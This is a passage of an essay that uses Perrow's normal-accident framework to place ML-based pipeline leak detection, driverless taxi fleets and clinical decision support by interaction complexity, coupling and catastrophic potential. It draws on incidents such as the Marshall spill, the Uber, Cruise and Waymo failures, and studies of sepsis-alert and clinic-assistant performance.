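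By the placement formula, Marshall was loosely coupled with respect to most of its harm. Ten hours passed before the first restart, and closing the valves took about a minute once someone knew why to close them. The staff lost those hours in diagnosis. Ohio's grid operators also lost nearly two hours in 2003, but their alarm system had failed silently, while Enbridge's alarms worked and people explained them away. Slack helps only when people know they need it, and at Marshall it may even have encouraged another restart attempt, because nothing visibly got worse in Edmonton while the staff waited.

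At San Bruno, PG&E's operators responded sensibly to the high pressure and began correcting it within about 20 minutes of the alarms, but they had no way of knowing that this pipe could not withstand the pressure that long. After it ruptured, the people living above it had almost no time to react.

### What machine learning does on pipelines

Leak detection is the most active area of research, but published accuracy figures can be misleading. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a model from the researchers' own program. The model used pressure readings from a six-meter laboratory pipe carrying air and water to decide whether the pipe had no leak, one leak or two. It was right 93.3 percent of the time when tested on later readings from flow conditions included in its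 training. The researchers then withheld each of the 15 flow conditions from training in turn and tested the model on that condition. Accuracy fell to 59.1 percent, compared with about 33 percent for random guessing. The model gave false alarms on 34.1 percent of the leak-free samples and missed 10.2 percent of the leaks.

Every other type of model tested also did worse on unseen conditions. We can't infer a detector's error rate in the field from tests on a short laboratory pipe, but the pattern is worrying because pipelines also leak under unusual conditions. Line 6B broke during a shutdown, and the later alarms came during startups with one station closed.

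Satellites offer an independent check on gas leaks. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (2025) tested methane detectors on 200 satellite images, 105 of which contained known plumes. The older method produced over 79,000 false alarms. A learned model cut that to about 5,600, but this is still about 28 per image, and a satellite can't monitor one pipe continuously.

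Machine learning can also help plan a pipeline's operation. *Efficient Detailed Scheduling of Multiproduct Pipelines using Action-Decoupled Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to scheduling lines that carry different products in turn. A schedule is advice if an operator reviews it before the pumps start. For compressor settings, conventional mathematics may be enough. In tests on models of real gas pipelines, Misra and colleagues' optimization method, which involves no learning, consistently beat approaches that imitated existing practice. Learned controllers that run a major pipeline's pumps or valves without a person's approval appear to still be at the research stage.

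### Why most leak alarms are false

Suppose that software checks a pipeline once an hour, or 8,760 times a year, and that a leak is present at just one of those checks. The software catches 90 percent of leaks and gives a false alarm at 1 percent of the checks without one. In an average year it will produce 0.9 real alarms and about 87.6 false ones (8,759 × 0.01). The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

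0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 87.6) ≈ 1 percent

Catching every leak would barely change this result. Designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 10,000 for half the alarms to be real. Operators would get nearly 3,000 false alarms a year at the error rates in Suleiman and colleagues' test.

Enbridge's experience was similar. Its analysts averaged between 1.6 and 4.2 calls about leak alarms per 12-hour shift in 2010, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. Even if ten of those calls had concerned real leaks, they would have made up less than 1 percent of the total. Few of the operators or shift leaders involved had ever seen a rupture.

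Adding sensors can increase false alarms. *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025), a study of water networks, warns that if each sensor has its own 5 percent false-alarm rate, the rate for the whole system can be much higher. With 20 independent sensors, at least one would give a false alarm in 64 percent of checks. To address this, the study proposes judging all the readings together.

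Requiring two detectors to agree is another remedy. If both had the error rates in the example and erred independently, they would produce 0.81 real alarms and about 0.88 false ones a year, so nearly half would be real. But detectors that use the same readings often make the same mistakes, and a closed valve or a startup could cause both to err.

Enbridge's staff distrusted a single alarm because leaks are rare, but they had much more evidence than one alarm. The pressure beyond Marshall stayed near zero, and the land there was fairly flat, which makes column separation less likely. Most of the oil was also missing. Enbridge's procedure told operators to treat a volume difference above 10 percent as a confirmed leak. A program applying that rule could have stopped the first restart. A model trained on past alarms might have done worse, because analysts had labeled so many of them as column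 separation.

### Would acting systems change the placement?

A system that can only stop the pumps and close valves would probably make an oil line safer, because a mistaken shutdown usually does little more than delay a delivery. It would still need care, because a normal shutdown can involve raising the pressure in part of the line. About 45 seconds before Line 6B broke, the operator had raised the pressure at a downstream valve as part of the normal shutdown. Shutting off gas is riskier because customers can lose their supply. Line 132 was one of three lines that supplied all the gas for San Francisco and the Peninsula. The NTSB describes newer shutoff valves that track a line's normal pressure changes and let operators override a closure. These valves give much of the benefit without a learned controller.

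A controller that chose pump settings all day would add more complexity. It could respond to a dead sensor as though pressure had fallen, and misleading level readings have caused similar trouble at a refinery. It could also weaken the pipe over several years while every reading stayed within its limit. Line 6B failed from corrosion fatigue, in which cracks grow as the pressure rises and falls, and a controller rewarded for saving energy might vary the pressure more often. No one has reported a controller causing such damage, but this hidden interaction is plausible, and engineers could reduce the risk by limiting pressure swings as well as peak pressure.

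Machine learning may be most useful for reading inspection data, well before a rupture. At Marshall, a junior analyst at the inspection contractor had correctly classified the defects as clusters of cracks, but a supervisor changed the label. The original label would probably have led Enbridge to dig up the pipe in 2005. Engineers deciding whether to dig have weeks to check a model's advice.

### Oil in open country and gas under a town

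An oil spill in open country mainly threatens land and water. The Marshall spill spread along about 38 miles of river, causing serious contamination, but less than Perrow feared from reactors. No one died, partly because of luck, since the oil gave off flammable vapor heavier than air.

A ruptured gas pipeline under a town can kill people within seconds. The San Bruno rupture killed eight, far below Perrow's threshold, but one beside a full school or stadium could kill many more. In 1989, vapor from a leaking pipeline near Ufa, in the Soviet Union, exploded as two passenger trains passed and killed more than 500 people. That line carried liquefied petroleum gas, whose vapor collects near the ground, while natural gas rises and disperses. A pipeline's catastrophic potential therefore depends on what it carries and who is nearby, and using a learned controller would not change these factors.

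### Placement

The system here is one long-distance pipeline with its stations, valves, sensors, control room and inspection program. It excludes refineries, local gas mains and the power plants the line supplies.

| | Interactions | Coupling | Catastrophic potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without machine learning** | Mostly linear, but with ambiguous readings during startups and shutdowns | Loose to moderate while operators can stop the line; tight once gas escapes under a town | Oil in open country: below Perrow's threshold. Gas near crowds: hundreds of deaths possible in a rare worst case |
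| **Machine learning advising** | Mostly linear | Looser if it speeds up diagnosis, unchanged if false alarms teach staff to ignore it | Unchanged |
| **Machine learning acting** | Somewhat more complex: new feedback, and possible slow damage to the pipe | Looser if it can only shut the line down; tighter if it also runs pumps and valves | Unchanged |

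## Driverless vehicle fleets

Pipeline operators who are unsure what is happening can usually stop the pumps with little disruption. Similarly, when a driverless taxi's software cannot resolve a situation, the car stops and connects to a remote employee for help. This is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but hundreds of cars stopping at once can block traffic across a city.

The term "driverless vehicles" therefore covers two systems that need to be placed separately on the chart. One is a single car among other road users. The other is a fleet of thousands of cars that share software, maps, a data network and a small remote staff. Alphabet's Waymo, the largest American operator, has over 4,000 cars in 15 US cities, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a *Fast Company* investigation.

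### The Uber crash of 2018

A driverless car repeats the same few steps many times a second. It detects objects, usually with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software then classifies each object and predicts where it will go, and a planning program chooses a path and speed. An error in one step passes to the next within a fraction of a second.

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. It was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) analyzed 48 public reports and documents on the crash.

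The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other". With each change it lost access to the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. Uber had not designed the software to predict where a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk was heading. With 1.5 seconds left, the software treated her as a stationary object. At 1.2 seconds it detected an emergency, but a function meant to prevent needless hard braking delayed any response by a second. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after it.

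Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking system whenever its own software was driving, and relied on the safety driver to brake in an emergency. She had been looking away from the road for about a third of the trip, and her phone was streaming a television show. Five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it had no system for checking that the remaining person was paying attention.

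Macrae sorts the causes of the crash into five groups: structural, organizational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or failed to know) and cultural. He built this framework from a single crash, so it cannot show how common each kind of cause is, but it shows why a placement on Perrow's chart has to include the company as well as the car. By Perrow's test, this was a component failure accident, because ordinary care, such as keeping the factory-installed automatic braking on or monitoring the driver, could have prevented it or made it less severe.

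### The Cruise collision of 2023

A collision in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, is harder to classify. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to reconstruct what happened next.

The insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent found the taxi could not have predicted the first collision. The taxi slowed slightly and hit the woman, then lost track of her because much of her body was outside the lidar's view. Its left wheel ran over her before the taxi stopped. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked her.

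According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, its cars were designed to either stay put or pull out of traffic after a collision. The response depended on factors such as where the car had been hit and how severe the collision seemed. The software misclassified this frontal impact as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. The software also failed to detect that the car was already in the lane next to the curb. The car moved forward about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour, dragging the woman underneath.

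At that speed, a car covers 20 feet in less than two seconds. Even with the extra time the car needed to accelerate, a remote employee could hardly have noticed the problem, understood it and stopped the car. A single car is tightly coupled in this sense, however many people are available to help it.

This collision was probably a component failure accident, though a less clear one than the Uber crash. A driver who has hit someone and cannot see where she is should not move the car, and Cruise could have written that rule without foreseeing this particular sequence. By Cruise's own account, the software registered a side impact with the pedestrian, so it had enough information to apply such a rule. There is still a good argument for calling the collision a system accident. The sensors had no faults. The software lost track of the woman, misclassified the impact and got the car's position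 wrong, and these errors combined with a rule that is sensible after most minor collisions, since a car left in traffic may cause another crash.

In either crash, the car could injure only its passengers and the people it hit before it stopped. A car that drove into a dense crowd could kill many people, but probably not hundreds. The consequences for Cruise extended to its whole fleet, because every car could have made the same mistake. Regulators revoked the company's permit, and it eventually shut down.

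### Waymo's safety record

Waymo compares its cars' crashes per million miles with estimates for human drivers in the areas where it operates. It counts outcomes such as injuries and airbag deployments, and adjusts some of the human figures because drivers do not report every crash. In 2025, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles. The cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than estimated for human drivers, though the margin of error was wide because such crashes are rare.

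Waymo's own employees did the study, which is one weakness. Another is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the comparison does not show that a Waymo is safer than a sober driver in a new car. Critics also point out that the fleet has driven too few miles to compare death rates. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the end of September 2025 Waymo had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver, a distance over which average human drivers would have had only one or two deaths.

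Crash rates also leave out disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A CNN investigation found both, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026). A good record on city streets may not carry over to faster roads. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The company linked the stoppage to its cars' recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

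The injury figures are still good evidence that a Waymo car hurts fewer people per mile than the average human driver. But because they are averages, they cannot show whether failures will happen one at a time or all at once.

### Two cars and one towed truck

On December 11, 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was towing backward. The pickup was angled across the center turn lane and the traffic lane. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had passengers, and the damage was minor.

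Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software mispredicted the towed pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. The second car had the same software and faced the same scene, so it made the same mistake. Two human drivers might also have misjudged the pickup, but one driver's error would be much weaker evidence of what the next would do.

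The shared software was a common-mode connection between cars that never touched or exchanged messages. It also let Waymo correct them all. The company began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and finished on January 12, 2024. The recall it filed that February covered up to 444 vehicles, according to KRTV's *Waymo issues recall after two self driving cars hit the same truck*.

### The San Francisco power cut

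On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. For several hours the company saw no notable problems. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual number, the answers slowed, and some cars sat waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

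CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for Waymo's entire fleet, which then had more than 2,500 cars. A moderate increase in requests can suddenly use up such a team's slack. If all 70 are free and each request takes two minutes, they can answer 35 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars wait very little, but at 40 the queue grows by five cars every minute, and after an hour a new request waits almost nine minutes.

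CBS also reported that the cars lost their cellular connection. In its filing, Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, which fits better with the cars driving normally for hours after the lights went out.

During the outage, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company logged as needing outside help. In over 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights, and Waymo notes that it cannot always tell from its records whether a car really needed help. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve.

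*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on the city's emergency services. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another was in the way of fire crews arriving at the substation, and a third blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came in between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

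The power cut thus increased the demand for emergency services and for Waymo's remote staff at the same time. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some robotaxis were also blocking others. He warned that clearing such a jam may be difficult if remote staff treat each car separately.

As in the flash crash, a precaution that protected each participant caused a disturbance when many used it at once. The confirmation request gave a single car a buffer at a dark intersection, but hundreds of cars were relying on the same small staff.

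The stoppage still fails Perrow's strict test for a system accident. Waymo conceded in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had set up the confirmation rule during its early deployment and was only now adapting it to its current scale. There had also been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to the hotline without an effective response, until the mayor sent a text message. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. A widespread power cut is also easy to foresee in a city that plans for earthquakes.

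### Stoppages in 2026

On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

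*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and stopped where they were, as programmed. Neither Baidu nor the police appear to have confirmed this. The commentary also mentions several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck for nearly two hours. Baidu's service in Wuhan was still suspended in July.

If this account is correct, Wuhan is a clearer case of shared failure than San Francisco. The San Francisco cars encountered dark traffic lights one by one, and most kept moving. In Wuhan, a single lost connection would have stopped many cars, whatever was happening on the streets around them.

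San Francisco had another stoppage on July 4, 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display and some ran out of power. Human drivers were stuck too, so the fleet was only partly responsible. But cars waiting in the same traffic jam drain their batteries together, so their reserve power is likely to run out when tow trucks are also stuck.

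### Why averages hide shared faults

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling in any hour. On average, one car stalls per hour:

1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

If the cars stall independently, the chance that exactly *k* of them stall in the same hour is approximately:

e⁻¹ ÷ k!

The chance that exactly ten cars stall in a given hour is about 1 in 10 million, and the chance of more than ten adds very little to this. The city would see ten or more cars stall in the same hour about once in 1,100 years.

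If a shared fault, such as a lost network connection, also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping every car in any given hour, it adds another 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 stalled car to the hourly average, doubling it. The chance of ten or more cars stalling in the same hour rises far more, to about 1 in 1,000, or once every six weeks. This is roughly 10,000 times the chance without the shared fault, and almost every time it happens, all 1,000 cars stop.

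A passenger would barely notice the change, since the chance of a stall in an hour's ride is still only 1 in 500. Company averages would show only that one fleet stalls twice as often as the other. To find out whether cars stall together, regulators need to know when and where each one stopped. San Francisco has asked the state to make that information public.

Real shared faults usually don't stop every car, as the one in this example does. A power cut, for instance, makes every car more likely to stall but doesn't stop them all. The example also assumes a rate for the shared fault that nobody has measured. It shows only that a rare shared fault can account for most of the risk of a mass stoppage while no more than doubling the average number of stalled cars.

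### From obstruction to catastrophe

A stopped fleet mostly obstructs. To kill hundreds of people directly, many cars would have to keep moving when they should stop. The number of deaths would depend on three quantities:

deaths ≈ cars affected × fatal crashes per car-hour × hours until the fleet stops

If a fault made each car in a fleet of 1,000 cause one fatal crash in every five hours of driving, the fleet would kill about 200 people an hour. During the San Francisco power cut, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend service. A similar delay would allow more than 180 deaths.

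In this example, the fault would have to cause deaths at some 800,000 times the rate of ordinary American traffic, which has about one death in four million hours of driving, assuming an average speed of 20 miles per hour. No reported failure has been nearly that severe, but companies have released software with milder faults of the same kind. Police in Austin, Texas, have reported Waymo cars that did not stop for school buses, and Waymo recalled its software over this problem in December 2025.

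An emergency brake that works independently of the driving software would reduce the danger considerably. It would act as an interlock on each car, so a fault in the shared software would not disable every safeguard at once. Uber removed this protection from its test cars when it switched off the factory emergency brake. A remote command to stop the fleet would also help, but only if it reached the cars, and stopping them in fast traffic could itself cause crashes.

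A fleet is more likely to contribute to many deaths by blocking emergency vehicles. SFMTA's filing describes an earthquake in which broken gas pipes start fires while stranded cars obstruct fire engines or evacuation routes. The earthquake would be the main cause, but the fleet could increase the number of deaths. The evidence so far is limited to delays, and San Francisco concedes that its records cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

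The remedies are fairly ordinary. Waymo now has an alert for spikes in requests about dark traffic lights, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for less help. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, called for backup remote staff in an interview in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). A draft Chinese standard goes further and would require cars to control themselves reasonably when remote help or communication fails. That requirement would loosen the coupling more reliably than extra staff, because the cars would no longer all depend on the same buffer.

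### What staged updates change

In a staged update, a company installs new software on a few cars, watches them, and then extends it to the rest. This limits the damage from a fault that appears in ordinary driving. If an update stalls every car that receives it, installing it on ten cars first will stall ten instead of 1,000. A fault as severe as the one in the example above would almost certainly show up at this stage, and track tests should reveal it even earlier. Uber, by contrast, could put new software on public roads before the software had passed a defined set of track tests.

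Staging works less well for faults that need an unusual trigger. Suppose each car meets the trigger on average once every 10,000 hours of driving. Ten cars driving around the clock for a day cover 240 hours and have about a 2 percent chance of revealing the fault. A hundred cars doing the same for a week cover 16,800 hours and have about an 81 percent chance. But if the trigger is a citywide power cut, even the larger test will miss the fault unless the power fails that week.

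Updating in stages also delays repairs. Waymo took 23 days to install its fix for the towed-truck problem across the fleet, so some cars kept the old software during that time. Running two versions at once can also cause problems, as it did at Knight Capital when seven servers had new code and the eighth did not. Staging does little to prevent problems with the shared network or remote staff, or to stop an attacker who can send an update to every car at once. It is a good safeguard against bad updates, but the most disruptive stoppages so far do not seem to have started with one.

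### Placement

This section covers two systems. The first is one car with its passengers and the road users around it. The second is a fleet in one city, with its software, maps, network, remote staff and emergency hotline. Both exclude the power grid and any general-purpose model that the cars share with other products. "Advising" means giving warnings or directions that a human driver can ignore. The Uber test car counts as acting because its software steered without waiting for approval.

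| | Interactions | Coupling | Catastrophic potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One car, without machine learning** | Mostly linear: the driver can see most hazards | Tight: a crash can take seconds | Below Perrow's threshold |
| **One car, machine learning advising** | Mostly linear | Tight, though an early warning can add a little time | Below Perrow's threshold |
| **One car, machine learning acting** | Moderately complex: hidden errors can combine between detection and planning | Tight: remote staff cannot prevent a crash that takes seconds | Below Perrow's threshold |
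| **Fleet, without machine learning** | Mostly linear: drivers make separate mistakes | Loose: other drivers can continue or find another route | Below Perrow's threshold |
| **Fleet, machine learning advising** | Mostly linear, though one wrong map can mislead many drivers | Loose while drivers can ignore the advice | Below Perrow's threshold |
| **Fleet, machine learning acting** | Complex: shared software, network and staff connect distant cars | Tight for shared faults; looser if each car can park safely without help | Usually obstructive; hundreds of deaths possible if a shared fault keeps cars from stopping, or if stalled cars block rescuers in a disaster |

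## Clinical decision support

In most hospitals, clinical decision support software makes a suggestion, and nothing happens to the patient until a clinician acts on it. A driverless taxi, by contrast, steers itself and contacts a person only when its software is unsure. Because a clinician must act first, decision support would belong among the complex but loosely coupled systems, in the same cell as universities. That placement is mostly right for software that only advises, but it depends on clinicians having the time to disagree and the habit of doing so, and a hospital can lose either without intending to.

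### From patient record to treatment

Clinical decision support is software that uses a patient's record to generate advice for the treating clinician. Nurses enter measurements and laboratories send test results. The software turns these into a score or a written comment, and displays an alert if the score passes a cutoff. The clinician then examines the patient, perhaps asks a colleague, and orders a test or a drug. A pharmacist may check the order before a nurse carries it out.

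Most of these steps have some slack. If an alert is false, the clinician loses a few minutes looking at the patient and finding nothing wrong, and a colleague or pharmacist can catch a bad order. Many orders are also reversible, since a doctor can stop an antibiotic after a day, although nobody can reverse a severe allergic reaction. The time available varies most. A patient with high blood pressure can often wait weeks for a corrected prescription, while a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may have only hours.

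The interactions are complex for reasons on Perrow's list. The program reads the record instead of observing the patient, so its information is indirect. Its advice also changes the notes clinicians write, which it then reads, creating a feedback loop. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) classifies AI that assists human operators as complex on similar grounds. In one of its examples, a highly reliable program and inattentive operators could together produce a complacent workplace. The paper's examples are hypothetical, but real ones have occurred in hospitals and clinics.

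### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical records software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

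The model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases, even though it issued alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. Alerts could have helped most for patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, but they identified just 183 of these patients, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Results also varied widely between hospitals. A common measure of such models is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Michigan's result was 0.63, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation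 of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across studies.

One likely weakness was that the model counted antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, so a doctor who had ordered them could get a warning about sepsis she already suspected. Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed this kind of problem and lets each hospital adjust the model using its own past data. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organizations still used the original.

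*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the same measure and beat the original at every site. The researchers set each site's cutoff so that the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases. At those cutoffs, between 13 and 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

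The model's correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis, depending on the site. That is long enough for a nurse to examine the patient and call a doctor, so the alerts give a hospital more slack. A missed case leaves the patient no worse off than before the model existed, provided clinicians keep looking for sepsis themselves and don't take the absence of an alert as good news. At Michigan, about 30 percent of patients with sepsis met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, too early for the model to score them reliably.

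The study also shows how hard it is to check a model already in use. The researchers identified suspected infections partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert can prompt a clinician to place those orders, so a false alarm could help produce the evidence that makes it look correct. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched models, which suggests that this effect was small. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

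### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Unlike a sepsis score, which covers one condition, a language model can be used for almost any patient. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, an assistant used at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Each time a clinician finished a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the program sent the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returned a green, yellow or red rating. Clinicians could ignore a yellow rating. They had to acknowledge a red one, but could then leave their decision unchanged.

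Penda gave a random half of its clinicians at 15 clinics access to the assistant from January 30 to April 18, 2025. The study compared 20,589 visits with the assistant to 18,990 without it. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the assistant, judged the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. From March onward, after an introductory month, clinicians with the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. For treatment errors, that is one fewer visit with an error in every 14.

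These results from ordinary clinics are encouraging, but they do not show that patients recovered better. Eight days after their visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and most patients did not answer the call. The physicians judged only what clinicians had written, and clinicians with the assistant wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Pairs of physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

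During the introductory month, clinicians who could see the assistant's ratings left almost as many red warnings unresolved as those who could not, and any reduction in treatment errors was too small to distinguish from chance. Penda's managers then coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. Among clinicians who could see the ratings, the share of visits ending with a red warning fell from 35–40 percent to 20 percent, while it stayed near 40 percent in the other group. Penda had also fixed some technical faults by then, so coaching does not explain the whole improvement.

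Some of those faults were complex interactions in Perrow's sense. In testing, acknowledging a red warning triggered a new check of the clinician's unfinished notes, which produced another red warning. Replies also slowed down when many clinicians used the assistant at once, much as Waymo's did when many cars requested help. Some clinicians filled in the record after the visit, when the patient might already have collected the medicine, so the advice came too late to act as a buffer.

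One infant with a fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the assistant produced several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen them, because at that stage the warnings did not always appear on the screen. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the assistant's advice caused harm.

### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

The Penda study mostly shows what clinicians do with useful advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians catch bad advice. They gave 44 physicians six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT, and for half of the physicians they inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. All 44 had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The physicians offered the flawed advice scored about 73 percent for diagnostic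 reasoning, compared with about 85 percent for the others.

This was a small trial with invented patients, and a doctor at a bedside would have more information than a page of text provides. But the physicians had recent training and no other patients waiting, advantages that many clinicians lack. The result is good evidence that human review catches only some errors, even when the reviewers have learned to expect them.

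Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. In a 2025 study of four Polish centers, doctors working without AI found a precancerous growth in 28 percent of colonoscopies before the centers introduced software that highlights possible growths, and in 22 percent afterward. The study was observational, so another change, such as in the mix of patients, may explain the drop. Penda's clinicians, by contrast, seemed to learn from their software. The share of visits in which their first attempt drew a red warning fell from 45 to 35 percent. An assistant that comments after the clinician decides may preserve skill better than one that points to the answer first, though neither study tested this.

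Reassuring outputs may be the hardest to question, because they don't give the clinician something specific to disagree with, as a red warning does. Penda added the green checkmark because clinicians had been waiting to see whether a warning was coming. Yet the physicians found treatment errors in about a third of the visits that ended with a green rating for treatment. That figure includes visits where the rating was hidden from the clinician.

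Too many alerts can also make human review ineffective. With the new Epic model, clinicians would have to review 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. At five minutes per alert, this would take two to three hours per case. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a patient, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate. As with pipeline leak alarms, staff have good reason to ignore most alerts when experience has shown them to be false, but they may then ignore a real one.

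If many hospitals used the same model, they would share these problems. Their doctors' judgments would be less independent than they might seem, because all of them would be reviewing advice with the same flaw. Local adjustment reduces this common-mode connection. The cutoff needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's settings. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's cutoff.

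### Automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin system acts without waiting for a clinician. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood sugar, but too much can make them unconscious or kill them. A sensor under the skin measures sugar every few minutes and sends the readings to a pump, whose program predicts future levels and adjusts the insulin. Control-IQ, a widely used system from the American company Tandem Diabetes Care, adjusts it every five minutes, based on a prediction 30 minutes ahead.

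No doctor could approve each of these doses, and the wearer is asleep for about a third of them. The system therefore relies on buffers its designers built in. It limits the size of automatic doses, cuts insulin when it predicts low sugar, and sounds an alarm if the sensor or pump fails. The wearer can also eat sugar or inject insulin by hand. These buffers are good enough that automated systems generally keep blood sugar in a safer range than manual control does.

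In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of the iPhone app that connects to its insulin pump. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, and the extra wireless traffic drained the pump's battery. The pump could then shut down earlier than the wearer expected and stop delivering insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the recall in its most serious class and counted 224 reported injuries and no deaths.

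The dosing program had worked correctly. A phone app stopped the insulin because the radio and the pump shared a battery, a common-mode connection that few wearers would have thought about. Longer battery testing would probably have revealed the problem, so by Perrow's test this was a component failure accident. It is weak evidence about machine learning, because Control-IQ's dosing follows mostly fixed rules, but it shows how coupling tightens when software acts. A wrong sepsis alert affects the patient only if someone responds to it, while a stopped pump can make a sleeping wearer seriously ill within hours unless an alarm wakes them.

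### AI prescription renewal in Utah

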